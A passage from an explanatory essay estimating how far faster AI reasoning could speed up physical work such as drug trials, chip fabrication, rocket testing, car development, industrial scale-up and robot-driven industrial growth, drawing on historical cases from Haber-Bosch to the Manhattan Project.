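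By the usual standard, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to help in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to help in both of two trials. With only one trial, the supporting evidence has to make up for that difference. Companies often run their two main trials at the same time, so dropping one probably does more to reduce the cost and the number of patients needed than to save time. It could still speed up recruitment when both trials would have competed for the same patients.

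### How AI-discovered drugs have fared in people

AI-discovered drugs have done well in phase I and about as well as other drugs in phase II. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes an analysis of about 60 molecules from companies built around AI, in which 80 to 90% succeeded in phase I but only about 40% in phase II. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled drugs at small companies had a 75% success rate in phase I, well above that of comparable drugs, but a typical rate in phase II. Both samples are small, and too few of the drugs in Roland's report had finished phase III to judge how they do there.

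The difference makes sense because the two phases test different things. Phase I mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which chemists can now design for. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen protein helps patients, which depends on whether the theory of the disease is right. If phase I success rose from 47% to 75% and nothing else changed, the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to about 10.6%. Companies would get more drugs from the same number of candidates, but each drug would take just as long to develop.

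Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has the most complete record. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills people within two to four years of diagnosis. AI helped choose the drug's target, the protein TNIK, and design the molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from the choice of target to a candidate ready for safety studies took about 18 months, and that the drug was acceptably safe in a phase I trial with 78 healthy people.

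In the phase 2a trial, an early phase II trial mainly about safety, 71 Chinese patients received a placebo or one of three dosing schedules of the drug for 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports similar rates of side effects across the groups, while *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* mentions rare liver problems. The amount of air patients could breathe out in one forced breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo. With about 18 people per group, the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval ran from a gain of 11 to a gain of 186 millilitres for that dose, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 millilitres for the placebo. Lung capacity is also a surrogate measure, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

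No later trial has reported whether the drug works. In July 2026 Insilico announced a phase III trial that will give 320 patients the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company skipped the larger phase II trial that would normally come first. In *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), the company's chief executive says the drug would be the first of its kind if it beat standard treatment and changed the course of the disease. Human testing has already taken more than four years, and if recruitment takes the usual 16 months, the last patient will finish in late 2028.

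### Whether better drugs need shorter trials

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it is worthwhile. He thinks an excellent drug could get through trials in about a year, and cites the COVID-19 vaccines.

The events formula supports the statistical part of this argument. A trial of a drug that lowers the hazard by 75% needs 22 events instead of 508. The argument also has a precedent in imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia. In its first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients who received an adequate dose. American regulators approved it in May 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it. That is much less than ten years, but nearly three times Amodei's figure.

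Teslo replies that a drug's chance of success is separate from the speed of its trial. Osteoporosis drugs can be tested unusually well in animals, using rats without ovaries, and 83.7% of their phase III trials succeed, compared with an average of about 58%. Those trials are still among the longest and largest in medicine, because fractures are infrequent and have many causes besides weak bones.

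She is right that confidence does not shorten a trial. A company may be almost certain that its drug reduces fractures by 25% and still need 508 fractures to prove it. But Amodei's argument depends mostly on larger effects, for which osteoporosis is a poor guide. A reader who replied to Teslo at Asimov Press imagined a drug that left every patient with a chronic disease healthy within a few months, and doubted that anyone would insist on a 15-year cycle of studies. That seems right for a disease that patients already have. The same reasoning would not apply to a drug that prevents a disease in healthy people, because most of them would have stayed healthy for years without it.

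Showing that a drug is safe is harder to speed up than showing that it works. For drugs that people take for long periods, international guidelines call for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug, including at least 100 for a full year. With fast recruitment and a fast review, the minimum time would be not far above Amodei's one year, although regulators accept less safety data for deadly diseases.

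Teslo's other objection is that AI systems for drug discovery learn mostly from cells and animals, and she expects them to need far more data from people before they can predict which drugs will work. Those data come from trials, especially small early ones that explore how a drug and a disease behave. If she is right, the first excellent drugs will depend on several rounds of these trials, so shortening each round matters a great deal. She recommends Australia's system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and the regulator only needs to be notified. According to her informal interviews with industry leaders, patients there get their first dose about twice as fast as in the United States.

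## Build-and-test cycles in chips, rockets and vehicles

Engineers who develop hardware seldom wait years for a test result, as doctors do in trials of preventive drugs, but they have to wait for someone to build each version. They design a chip, rocket or car, have it made, test it and correct the design. If the test reveals a serious fault, they go round again:

project time = number of cycles × (design or correction + fabrication + testing)

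### Many quick builds or a few careful ones

One way to save time is to build early, accept that most versions will fail, and learn from each failure. The other is to analyse a design at length and build it only once or twice.

Suppose fabrication and testing take four months per version. A team that spends two months on each design, with a one in five chance that it works, needs five versions on average and takes 30 months. A team that spends 18 months on each design, with a four in five chance, needs 1.25 versions on average and takes 27.5 months. The two strategies are about equally fast. But if the design work took no time, the first team would still need 20 months and the second only five. This invented example suggests that faster design strengthens the case for analysing each version carefully before building it, as long as analysis can find the faults.

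### Why a new chip takes months to make

Chip designers already rely heavily on analysis, because mistakes are expensive. They describe in code what the chip should do, check the description, and use software to turn it into a layout of transistors and wires. The factory then makes a set of masks, which are stencils for the chip's many layers. A set for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars, according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip design software. The wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, then spend three to four months in the factory.

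Much of that time is spent waiting. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, written before 7-nanometre chips went into production, predicted that they would have 80 to 85 layers and reported that factories take 1 to 1.5 days per layer on average. A machine may need only a minute for each wafer, but wafers travel in batches of 25, and each batch queues for the next machine. Owners keep the machines busy because they are expensive, which makes the queues long. A factory with plenty of idle machines could work much faster. One reader of the article, evidently with experience of the problem, commented that good factories often aim for a total time two to three times the theoretical minimum. On that basis, a wafer that never had to queue might take five to eight weeks.

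Cadence, which sells chip design software, reported around 2016 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had reached 0.6 days per layer on some established processes. So the wait depends partly on how the manufacturer chooses to use its factory. Better scheduling could shorten it, but rushing every wafer would mean making fewer chips or buying more machines.

### How often the first version works

Verification, or checking a design before it is made, takes roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey that included 320 people working on chip projects. Even so, Siemens EDA found that only 5% reported that the first version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The historical rate was around 30%, as Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports.

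The company sells verification software, and in 2024 it changed how it recruits participants, so the long-term decline is less certain than the fall since then. Many participants work on processors and AI chips, which are especially complicated. Harry Foster, who leads the research, doesn't think the data indicate a single cause.

The success rate is low even though engineers can simulate chips unusually well. Wong and colleagues describe emulators that run a design about 1,000 times faster than ordinary simulation software, so programmers can boot an operating system on the design months before the chip exists. But a circuit with 1,000 one-bit memory cells has 2^1000 possible states, far too many to test one by one. Engineers can prove that some parts always behave correctly, but these proofs become unmanageable for large designs.

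Logic errors remain a major reason for making another version of a chip. Finding them requires no new measurements, so an AI that reasons better could plausibly avoid whole build-and-test cycles. Faults in power supply or timing can be harder to predict, because they depend partly on how the factory's transistors turn out.

AI already helps engineers compare chip architectures, write tests and find bugs, but there is little independent evidence of how much time this saves. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported that an AI system could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Other researchers disputed how the system compared with existing software, and arranging blocks is only one of many steps in designing a chip. Most projects in the 2026 survey were still behind schedule.

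Suppose a chip takes two years to design and verify, and needs three versions. Each version takes four months for masks and fabrication and one month for testing, and engineers spend a month on corrections after each of the first two. The project takes 41 months, of which 26 (63%) are spent mostly on thinking. If thinking were instant, the project would take 15 months, making it 2.7 times as fast. If better verification also made the first version work, the project would take five months, making it about eight times as fast.

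### What rocket flights revealed

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is the best-known user of the quick-build strategy. Its first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit. Starship, its largest, made 15 test flights between April 2023 and November 2026, on average 93 days apart. The table gives some of the faults that earlier analysis and ground tests had missed or underestimated:

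| Flight | Date | Time since previous flight | Fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 1, first | March 2006 | – | A corroded nut let fuel leak and catch fire |
| Falcon 1, second | March 2007 | 12 months | Sloshing propellant made the upper stage lose control |
| Falcon 1, third | August 2008 | 16 months | Leftover thrust pushed the first stage into the second after they separated |
| Starship, first | April 2023 | – | The exhaust broke up the concrete under the launch pad |
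| Starship, second | November 2023 | 7 months | Dumping spare oxygen led to a fire in the upper stage |
| Starship, seventh | January 2025 | 2 months | Vibration much stronger than in ground tests caused leaks |
| Starship, ninth | May 2025 | nearly 3 months | A part failed in the system that keeps the fuel tank pressurised |

A better reasoner might have prevented several of these failures. SpaceX's engineers knew that propellant could slosh but judged the risk small. The leftover thrust on Falcon 1's third flight did not show up in ground tests because the pressure in the engine was lower than the surrounding air pressure. Someone who asked what would happen in a vacuum could have predicted the thrust. But a rocket has thousands of possible faults, and before the flight nobody knew that this one mattered. The vibration on Starship's seventh flight would probably have been harder to predict.

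Redesigning a rocket can introduce new faults. SpaceX first flew the third version of Starship in May 2026, seven months after the previous flight. One of the booster's 33 engines shut down early, and others failed to run properly on the way back (Spaceflight Now, *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch*, 2026). On a July test flight, the booster exploded as it hit the sea (Cameron and Kovac, *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight*, 2026).

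Starship reached orbit for the first time in September, despite losing an engine on each stage, according to Universe Today's *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*. On the next flight, in November, the launch tower caught the returning upper stage, but the booster aborted its landing and exploded above the sea, according to Engadget's *SpaceX successfully catches Starship after launch for the first time* (2026). SpaceX had already caught boosters from the first version of Starship.

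NASA took the opposite approach with its Space Launch System. The rocket first flew in November 2022, 11 years after the agency announced it, and sent an uncrewed Orion capsule round the Moon. But the capsule's heat shield lost chunks of material on its return, and NASA took about two years to explain why. Gas had built up inside the material. Ground tests had not revealed the problem because they heated the material more strongly than the flight did, which let the gas escape. The rocket did not fly again until more than three years after its first flight.

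These records don't show which strategy is faster. NASA reused Space Shuttle engines, while SpaceX is trying to make the whole rocket reusable, which is harder. SpaceX also deliberately kept Starship's earlier flights short of orbit.

The shortest gap between flights gives a rough upper limit on how much time instant thinking could save per cycle. Falcon 1 reached orbit eight weeks after its third failure, because the next rocket was nearly ready and the main fix was to wait longer before separating the stages. Starship's shortest gap was 37 days. If every gap had been that short, the programme would have moved 2.5 times as fast. Thinking therefore took up at most about 60% of the average gap, and probably much less, since SpaceX also had to build rockets, repair the launch pad and wait for permission to fly. Foreseeing faults could save more time than diagnosing them faster, because it would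 make some flights unnecessary.

### How Chinese carmakers halved development time

China's newer electric-car companies take about 24 months to develop a model, compared with 40 to 50 months or more at other companies, according to McKinsey's *Automotive product development*. The consultancy estimates how much each difference contributes:

| Difference | Months saved |
| --- | --- |
| More efficient testing, with more simulation and fewer prototypes | 9–11 |
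| Developing software separately from hardware | 3–10 |
| Making more parts in-house and working closely with suppliers | 3–4 |
| Making moulds and press tools sooner | 1–4 |
| Simpler model ranges and more shared parts | 1–3 |
| Faster decisions | 1–3 |

The savings add up to 18 to 35 months, while the gap is 16 to 26 months, so some of the savings probably overlap. The savings are also estimates based on company announcements and interviews.

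Developing software separately from hardware lets carmakers correct some faults remotely. Transport Topics' *'China Speed' Is the Global Auto Industry's New Benchmark* describes a Leapmotor executive who noticed a braking fault on a German motorway and reported it before going into a meeting. By the time he came out, engineers in China had sent the car an update. By contrast, a former Volkswagen supplier told Reuters that changing the colour of the trees on a navigation screen had required 75,000 kilometres of road tests.

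Mwanaspoti's *How China's new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla*, a reprint of the Reuters investigation, includes that interview. It also identifies a cause missing from McKinsey's list. Employees of Chinese carmakers often work six 12-hour days a week, 80% more than a 40-hour week. Teams also work on different parts of the car at the same time, while older companies tend to pass the design from one department to the next. AI could add working hours and improve coordination without exhausting employees.

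Some of the time saved comes from testing less. TechSpot reports that Chinese electric-car companies drive prototypes about 600,000 kilometres on average to test durability, compared with about 3 million for foreign brands. Chinese cars do well in European crash tests, but those tests are little help in predicting how a car will hold up after ten years. Toyota employees who worked with the Chinese company BYD told Reuters they worried about long-term reliability.

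Chinese regulators have similar concerns. Carscoops' *Chinese Brands Got So Fast At Developing New Cars* (2026) reports that proposed rules would double compulsory road testing of electric and hybrid cars to 30,000 kilometres. A car driven 1,000 kilometres a day would need 30 days instead of 15. Testers can split a larger total distance among more cars, but that doesn't let them find out any sooner what happens to one car after 300,000 kilometres.

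Nissan's finance chief told the Financial Times that moving from a digital model to production takes an "incompressible" 12 months. If the earlier work took no time, a 24-month project would go twice as fast and a 45-month project nearly four times as fast. Renault expects to develop one small car, the Dacia Hipster, in 16 months. If the same 12 months applied there, instant design would shorten the project by only a quarter. But the 12 months is one company's estimate for present methods, and better tools for making moulds or installing production lines could reduce it.

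### Chips and the speed of AI progress

Chips matter doubly because AI runs on them. Better chips allow developers to train and run more capable AI, which can then help to design still better chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three such feedback loops:

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delays | Chance of accelerating by itself |
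| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Algorithms, training data and ways of using models | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Months to adapt factories and many months to make the chips | 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build factories | 80% |

A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, so that each advance takes less time than the last. The percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the software loop first because it is entirely virtual and has the shortest delays. Chip production would probably come last because it requires capable robots as well as new factories.

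The chip-technology loop takes longer than making one chip. A factory can start on a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many chips as already exist would take about a year. They note that developers could get enough for their largest training runs sooner by giving those runs a bigger share. Based on the first-silicon figures, corrections would probably add several months, unless AI becomes much better at verification.

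Software progress could continue for a while on existing chips. If software became 1,000 times as efficient, matching a model that now takes three months to train would take about two hours, though developers would probably use much of the gain to train better models. Davidson and colleagues find it fairly plausible that software would improve rapidly by about this much and then slow down, after which further rapid progress would depend on hardware. They cite a 4.2-fold yearly increase in computing power for training. At that rate, another thousandfold gain from hardware alone would take nearly five years.

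How much software can improve depends on how well thought can replace large experiments on AI models. It could improve a lot with a fixed number of chips if Davidson's best guess for σ is right, but very little if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, which was close to zero, is right.

The 65% chance for chip technology may be too high. Davidson and colleagues base it partly on past data, in which doubling all research inputs for computer hardware, including laboratories and test wafers as well as researchers, led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar. They acknowledge that doubling only the thinking would lead to fewer doublings, but still expect more than one.

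Wong and colleagues report that customers had an early design kit (a set of rules and models for designing chips) for Intel's 18A manufacturing process in September 2022, and that Intel launched its first 18A processors in January 2026. Early kits rely on simulation, but later ones need measurements from test chips. If each round of full test wafers takes three and a half months, only about 11 rounds could be run one after another in those 40 months.

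In response to such worries, Davidson and colleagues argue that AI progress in the faster loops would help shorten the slower ones. A factory can already shorten the wait for test wafers by moving urgent batches to the front of each queue. That could bring results back in weeks, but the factory would make fewer chips for running AI in the meantime.

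## From laboratory result to mass production

Once a prototype works, someone still has to make it by the thousand or by the tonne, a step engineers call scale-up. Scale-up often goes wrong because a large vessel or a factory line behaves differently from the laboratory version.

### Why a bigger vessel behaves differently

A reaction that gives off heat does so throughout the liquid, but the vessel loses heat only through its walls. A vessel ten times larger in each dimension holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times the wall area, so each litre has a tenth of the cooling surface. To lose heat as fast as the reaction produces it, the temperature difference between the liquid and the coolant has to be about ten times as large. If a flask runs 2 °C above its cooling water, the large vessel runs 20 °C above. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C, so the extra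 18 °C makes such a reaction about 3.5 times as fast. The faster reaction releases more heat, which warms the vessel further, and the reaction can run out of control.

T2 Laboratories, a small company in Florida, had tested a process for making a petrol additive in one-litre vessels. Its production reactor held about 9,300 litres, and a vessel that size has a twenty-first as much cooling surface per litre as a one-litre vessel of the same shape. In December 2007 the cooling failed, and at about 200 °C a second reaction began that the company didn't know about. The reactor exploded, killing four people.

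Companies still prefer big vessels because they are cheaper per tonne. By a common rule of thumb, cost rises with the 0.6 power of capacity, so a vessel with ten times the capacity costs only about four times as much. If robots made equipment very cheap to build, companies could more often use many small vessels instead of one big one, which would avoid part of the problem of scaling up.

Other faults appear only over time or in large quantities. A factory buys cheaper ingredients than a laboratory does, and when it recycles unused material, impurities build up. Equipment that works for an afternoon may corrode within a month. A yield high enough to publish may be too low to make money, and a rare ingredient may not exist in the necessary amounts. Customers then have to qualify the product, which means testing whether every batch is the same and lasts long enough.

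A pilot plant is a small version of the whole process. Engineers run it for months on factory-grade ingredients to find these faults before anyone pays for the full plant. It also produces samples for customers to test.

### Ammonia in four years

Fritz Haber worked on making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen between 1903 and 1909. According to Johnson (2023), the physical chemistry he needed was already in place. In July 1909 he showed the chemical company BASF an apparatus that made about 80 grams an hour. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process* dates the start of the full plant to 9 September 1913 and puts its output in the first year at 40 tonnes a day. That is about 20,000 times the output of Haber's apparatus, reached in little more than four years.

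Carl Bosch led the work at BASF. As Flavell-While explains in *Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch*, Haber's catalyst contained osmium, of which the world had only a few kilograms. Bosch's assistant Alwin Mittasch ran some 20,000 experiments to perfect one based on iron oxide, using 24 small reactors day and night for several years. Haber's method of making hydrogen did not suit large volumes either, so the team extracted it from a mixture with carbon monoxide by cooling the gas to −205 °C.

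Steel reactors for making ammonia were harder to build at a larger scale. The small reactors needed only air cooling, and their inner parts were under little stress. The first larger tubes burst after 80 hours because hot hydrogen had removed carbon from the steel and made it brittle. Bosch lined the pressure vessel with soft steel and made holes in the outer jacket so that hydrogen seeping through the lining could escape. The jackets still buckled until he heated the reactor from the inside, and the compressors failed at least once a day until his team built its own.

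A better reasoner might have foreseen the brittle steel, since chemists knew that hydrogen can react with carbon. It could at least have asked for an 80-hour test of a steel sample before anyone built a reactor. But BASF needed about 16 months to build the plant, starting in the spring of 1912. Even if everything before that had been instant, getting from Haber's demonstration to a finished plant would have taken 16 months instead of 50, which is about three times as fast.

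### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography in 33 years

Lithography machines print the pattern of a chip with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer details. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT reported the first images made with light now called extreme ultraviolet (EUV). Chipmakers began to use it for mass production around 2019.

Much of the delay in using extreme ultraviolet light to make chips came from missing knowledge. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light, and only 2% is left after 11 reflections, so the source has to be very bright. The Dutch company ASML and its suppliers make the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser. Around 2011, their sources produced about 10 watts, enough for only a few wafers an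 hour. In 2017, they reached the 250 watts that factories needed.

The development of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography also depended on money and demand. The American government stopped funding it in 1996, and a group of companies led by Intel took over the following year. Meanwhile, chipmakers kept finding ways to print finer patterns with the older 193-nanometre light, first by putting water between the lens and the wafer and then by exposing the same layer several times. While these methods worked, chipmakers had less reason to pay for EUV. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion developing the technology.

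### Perovskite solar cells after 15 years

Perovskites are crystals that absorb sunlight well in a layer less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Tsutomu Miyasaka's group in Yokohama made the first perovskite solar cells in 2009, which turned 3.8% of the light into electricity and lasted for minutes. Laboratory cells now exceed 26%, close to the best silicon cells, but most records come from cells smaller than a fingernail. Researchers often make these by spreading a drop of solution evenly over a spinning piece of glass. This method does not work for a panel of two square metres.

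In September 2024 the British company Oxford PV shipped what it called the first commercial panels to combine perovskite with silicon. In 2025 Chinese companies opened factories that can each make about a gigawatt of perovskite panels a year, while the world installs more than 600 gigawatts of solar panels each year.

Customers expect solar panels to last 25 years, but moisture, heat and light degrade perovskites. Manufacturers heat panels to speed up ageing. If the rate of damage doubles with every 10 °C, a panel at 85 °C ages 64 times as fast as one at 25 °C, and 25 years of wear takes nearly five months. But this works only if heat causes the damage. In sunlight, charged atoms drift through the crystal and partly return at night, so a test under constant conditions may overstate or understate the damage. An AI that reasons better could design a more reliable test, but checking it would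 require panels that had aged outdoors for years.

### How long new materials take, and why

The usual estimate of 10 to 20 years for new materials appears in the document that launched the US government's Materials Genome Initiative in 2011. One of its examples is the lithium-ion battery, which it says took 20 years, from the mid-1970s to the late 1990s, to come into wide use.

Such figures depend heavily on the choice of dates. Akira Yoshino built a prototype close to the modern lithium-ion battery in 1985, and Sony sold the first commercial ones in 1991, so counting from prototype to first sale gives six years for the same invention. The estimates also come mostly from well-known successes. Materials that never reached the market, or haven't reached it yet, have no lag to measure.

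An average also mixes delays that AI would affect differently:

| Cause of delay | Example | What AI could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing knowledge | Brittle steel, weak EUV sources | Foresee faults and design better tests |
| Capital | A new sponsor for EUV | Reduce the cost and risk, but someone still has to pay |
| Demand | Older lithography still worked | Little, unless it makes the new product much cheaper |
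| Caution | 25-year life of solar panels | Improve predictions, which customers still have to trust |

Nobody seems to have measured how the 10 to 20 years divide among these causes. The ammonia case suggests that a few years can be enough when a rich company badly wants the product and can recognise failure within hours or days. Bosch (1932) recalled in *The development of the chemical high pressure method* that high-pressure chemistry as a whole had occupied hundreds of scientists over about 25 years, and AI could easily supply that kind of labour.

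### Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion

So far the number of factories and machines has stayed fixed or grown slowly. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make that number grow very fast, because robots could build the factories that build more robots.

In the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs human workers. Cameras and microphones would let it advise each worker in real time and reorganise whole firms. They estimate that this would double the output of the average worker, triple that of the average firm, and double the number of manual workers as people lost office jobs, for a combined gain of about tenfold. The tripling is based on the gap between top firms and average ones, but part of that gap may reflect better workers or machines. If so, the estimate counts some gains twice.

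In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making robots. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would at first double in about a year. They reach this figure in two ways:

- American manufacturers produce about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of buildings and machines, so the stock could copy itself in about two years. Superhuman management might make it two to four times as productive.
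- A $100,000 robot that works day and night, twice as well as a person on $40,000 a year, earns its own cost in five months. New factories would stretch this to one or two years, and cheap AI labour might halve it again.

The third stage uses very small machines that copy themselves, with doubling times of days or weeks. The evidence for these doubling times is that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

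Growth speeds up because production gets cheaper with experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The doubling time would fall below three days after 21 doublings, or just under six years. If it halved only after every five doublings, reaching that point would take about ten years. Davidson and Hadshar admit that they have no reliable data on how quickly robot growth would speed up, and that a single type of equipment that improved slowly could limit overall growth.

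A reader on LessWrong objected to *The Industrial Explosion* on the grounds that solar panels have to collect enough energy to make their replacements, which takes today's panels about a year. Even if all their output went into making more panels, the number could double no faster than about every eight months. To double in three days, panels would have to repay the energy used to make them about 85 times faster. Very thin materials such as perovskites might help, but the glass and frame also take energy to make. Fruit flies don't face this limit because they eat food that plants have already made.

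### Growth worked out industry by industry

Davidson and Hadshar's first estimate leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on. Binder (2026) includes them in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017. He assumes that AI and robots can replace all human labour and production methods otherwise stay the same. Under these assumptions, the economy's physical output would double about once a year if it reinvested everything, or every 20 months if it reinvested half. Robots that cost ten times as much would hardly change the result, because they would be a small part of all the equipment.

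Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow like that immediately. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder calculates how quickly it could change while people kept their present standard of living. Machinery output could double within months, but electricity output could not double within two years even with maximum reinvestment. With half of output reinvested and a six-month delay before new equipment starts working, electricity output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. With 30% reinvested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

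Binder argues in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* that these figures are conservative, because present methods save on expensive human labour and rely on equipment that lasts for decades, and an automated economy would use different methods.

Jones and Tonetti's weak links are the obvious objection. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of labour. Moving workers helps with tasks that need more labour, but not with a 25-year durability test or a process that only one supplier has mastered.

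Several readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* thought advanced chips would be the bottleneck, and one singled out EUV lithography. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment, but that he had not investigated them in detail. The tables are weak evidence here because they assume that more spending can expand each industry proportionally. ASML, the only company that makes EUV machines, sold 44 of them in 2024.

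### Robots, factories, power and mines today

Actual growth is far slower than in these models, as one would expect while robots can't yet do most jobs. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025. At that rate, the stock doubles in eight years. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots that year, more than half of them in China. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029.

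Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster, from a tiny base. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that companies made about 16,000 in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months, though most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes. Current world output of these gearboxes would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other products used them.

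A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. Denain and Rivière studied sudden surges in demand, such as those for tanks, artillery shells and wartime penicillin, and found that in the most comparable cases they multiplied the yearly growth factor of production by 1.4 to 2.2. If capable robots caused such a surge at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Ten million robots working around the clock would work as many hours as about 42 million people on a 40-hour week, or a little over 1% of the world's workers. The production estimate assumes that people run the factories and leaves out robots that build robots, so it mainly applies to the first few years.

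Electricity looks like a tighter limit than robots. World consumption has recently grown by 3 to 4% a year, which doubles it in about 20 years, so Binder's doubling time of 4.3 years would be a drastic change. He expects mining to matter less, because it makes up only about 1% of output. Even if copper and nickel mines needed two to three times as much equipment per tonne, growth would slow only slightly. Oil is the exception, since building four times today's capital stock with present methods would use up most of the reserves.

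New mines have typically taken more than 15 years to go from discovery to production, mostly because of the exploration, studies and permits needed before construction begins. AI could shorten the studies and governments could speed up permitting, but companies would still have to drill to find out what is underground.

The supply of easily mined metal would eventually limit much larger economies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that raising world energy use a hundredfold with today's solar technology would take 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the amount in known and estimated deposits. The paper suggests mining lower-grade ore or using other metals, which would require new processes that would also have to be scaled up.

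The supply of laboratory equipment matters more for research than the overall size of the economy. If that supply grew only as fast as electricity in Binder's middle case, it would quadruple in 6.6 years and raise the earlier ceilings on the rate of progress by a factor of 2.8. But laboratories use a very small share of the world's machines and power, so they could get far more equipment long before electricity doubled. The supply of ordinary incubators, furnaces and robot arms could grow first, because many companies already know how to make them. Instruments that depend on methods only one supplier has mastered, as EUV machines do, would probably take longer.

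## The fastest scientific mobilizations on record

Governments have occasionally given a technical project nearly unlimited money and first claim on people and materials. These projects are the best evidence of how far people have managed to compress physical work. The table sets five of them against something similar that went at a more ordinary pace:

| Project | Dates | Time taken | Slower comparison | Speed-up |
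| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | August 1942 – August 1945 | 3 years | Britain's first atomic bomb, nearly 6 years | 1.9 |
| Wartime penicillin | July 1941 – June 1944 | 3 years | Nothing close enough | – |
| Apollo | May 1961 – July 1969 | 8 years | Current American Moon programme, no landing after almost 9 years | at least 1.1 |
| Human Genome Project | October 1990 – April 2003 | 12.5 years | Its own 15-year plan | 1.2 |
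| Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | January – December 2020 | 11 months | Mumps vaccine of 1967, 4 years | about 4 |

These comparisons are rough. For example, Britain spent far less than the United States, but some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb and knew that it worked. New vaccines more often take about ten years, and using that as the baseline would raise the last figure to nearly 11. That is the only speed-up close to tenfold, and it leaves out a lot of earlier research.

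### The Manhattan Project

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split. By the time the US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, physicists had good reason to think that uranium-235 and plutonium would each work in a bomb, but nobody knew how to produce enough of either.

*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) describes how the project's leaders considered four methods for making bomb fuel in May 1942, could not tell which was best, and recommended pursuing all of them. Three separated uranium-235 from natural uranium, which contains only 0.7% of it. The fourth used a reactor to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. The leaders dropped one separation method, the centrifuge, that November because its parts kept failing, and added another in 1944. No single separation method produced enough enriched uranium, so engineers ran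 three in sequence, feeding the slightly enriched uranium from one plant into the next.

The Manhattan Project also skipped most of its pilot plants. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnets of the first electromagnetic separation unit. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, shut the unit down in December 1943, and the first four units did not run together until April, four months late. A pilot plant might have revealed the fault, but building one would have taken months.

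The bomb designers at Los Alamos worked on a gun that fired one piece of nuclear material into another, and on implosion, which used explosives to squeeze a ball of it. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium made in a reactor might contain an isotope that would set off a gun bomb too early. The laboratory could confirm this only after a reactor had produced some plutonium to measure, and it gave up on a plutonium gun in July 1944. A small group had been working on implosion since 1943, so the laboratory could switch to that design and test a bomb a year later.

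### Hiroshima in three months

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's events happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. They mainly want to show how little time people would have for decisions, and they say real acceleration would be uneven. Still, those three months can be compared with the time the project's plants took to build and run.

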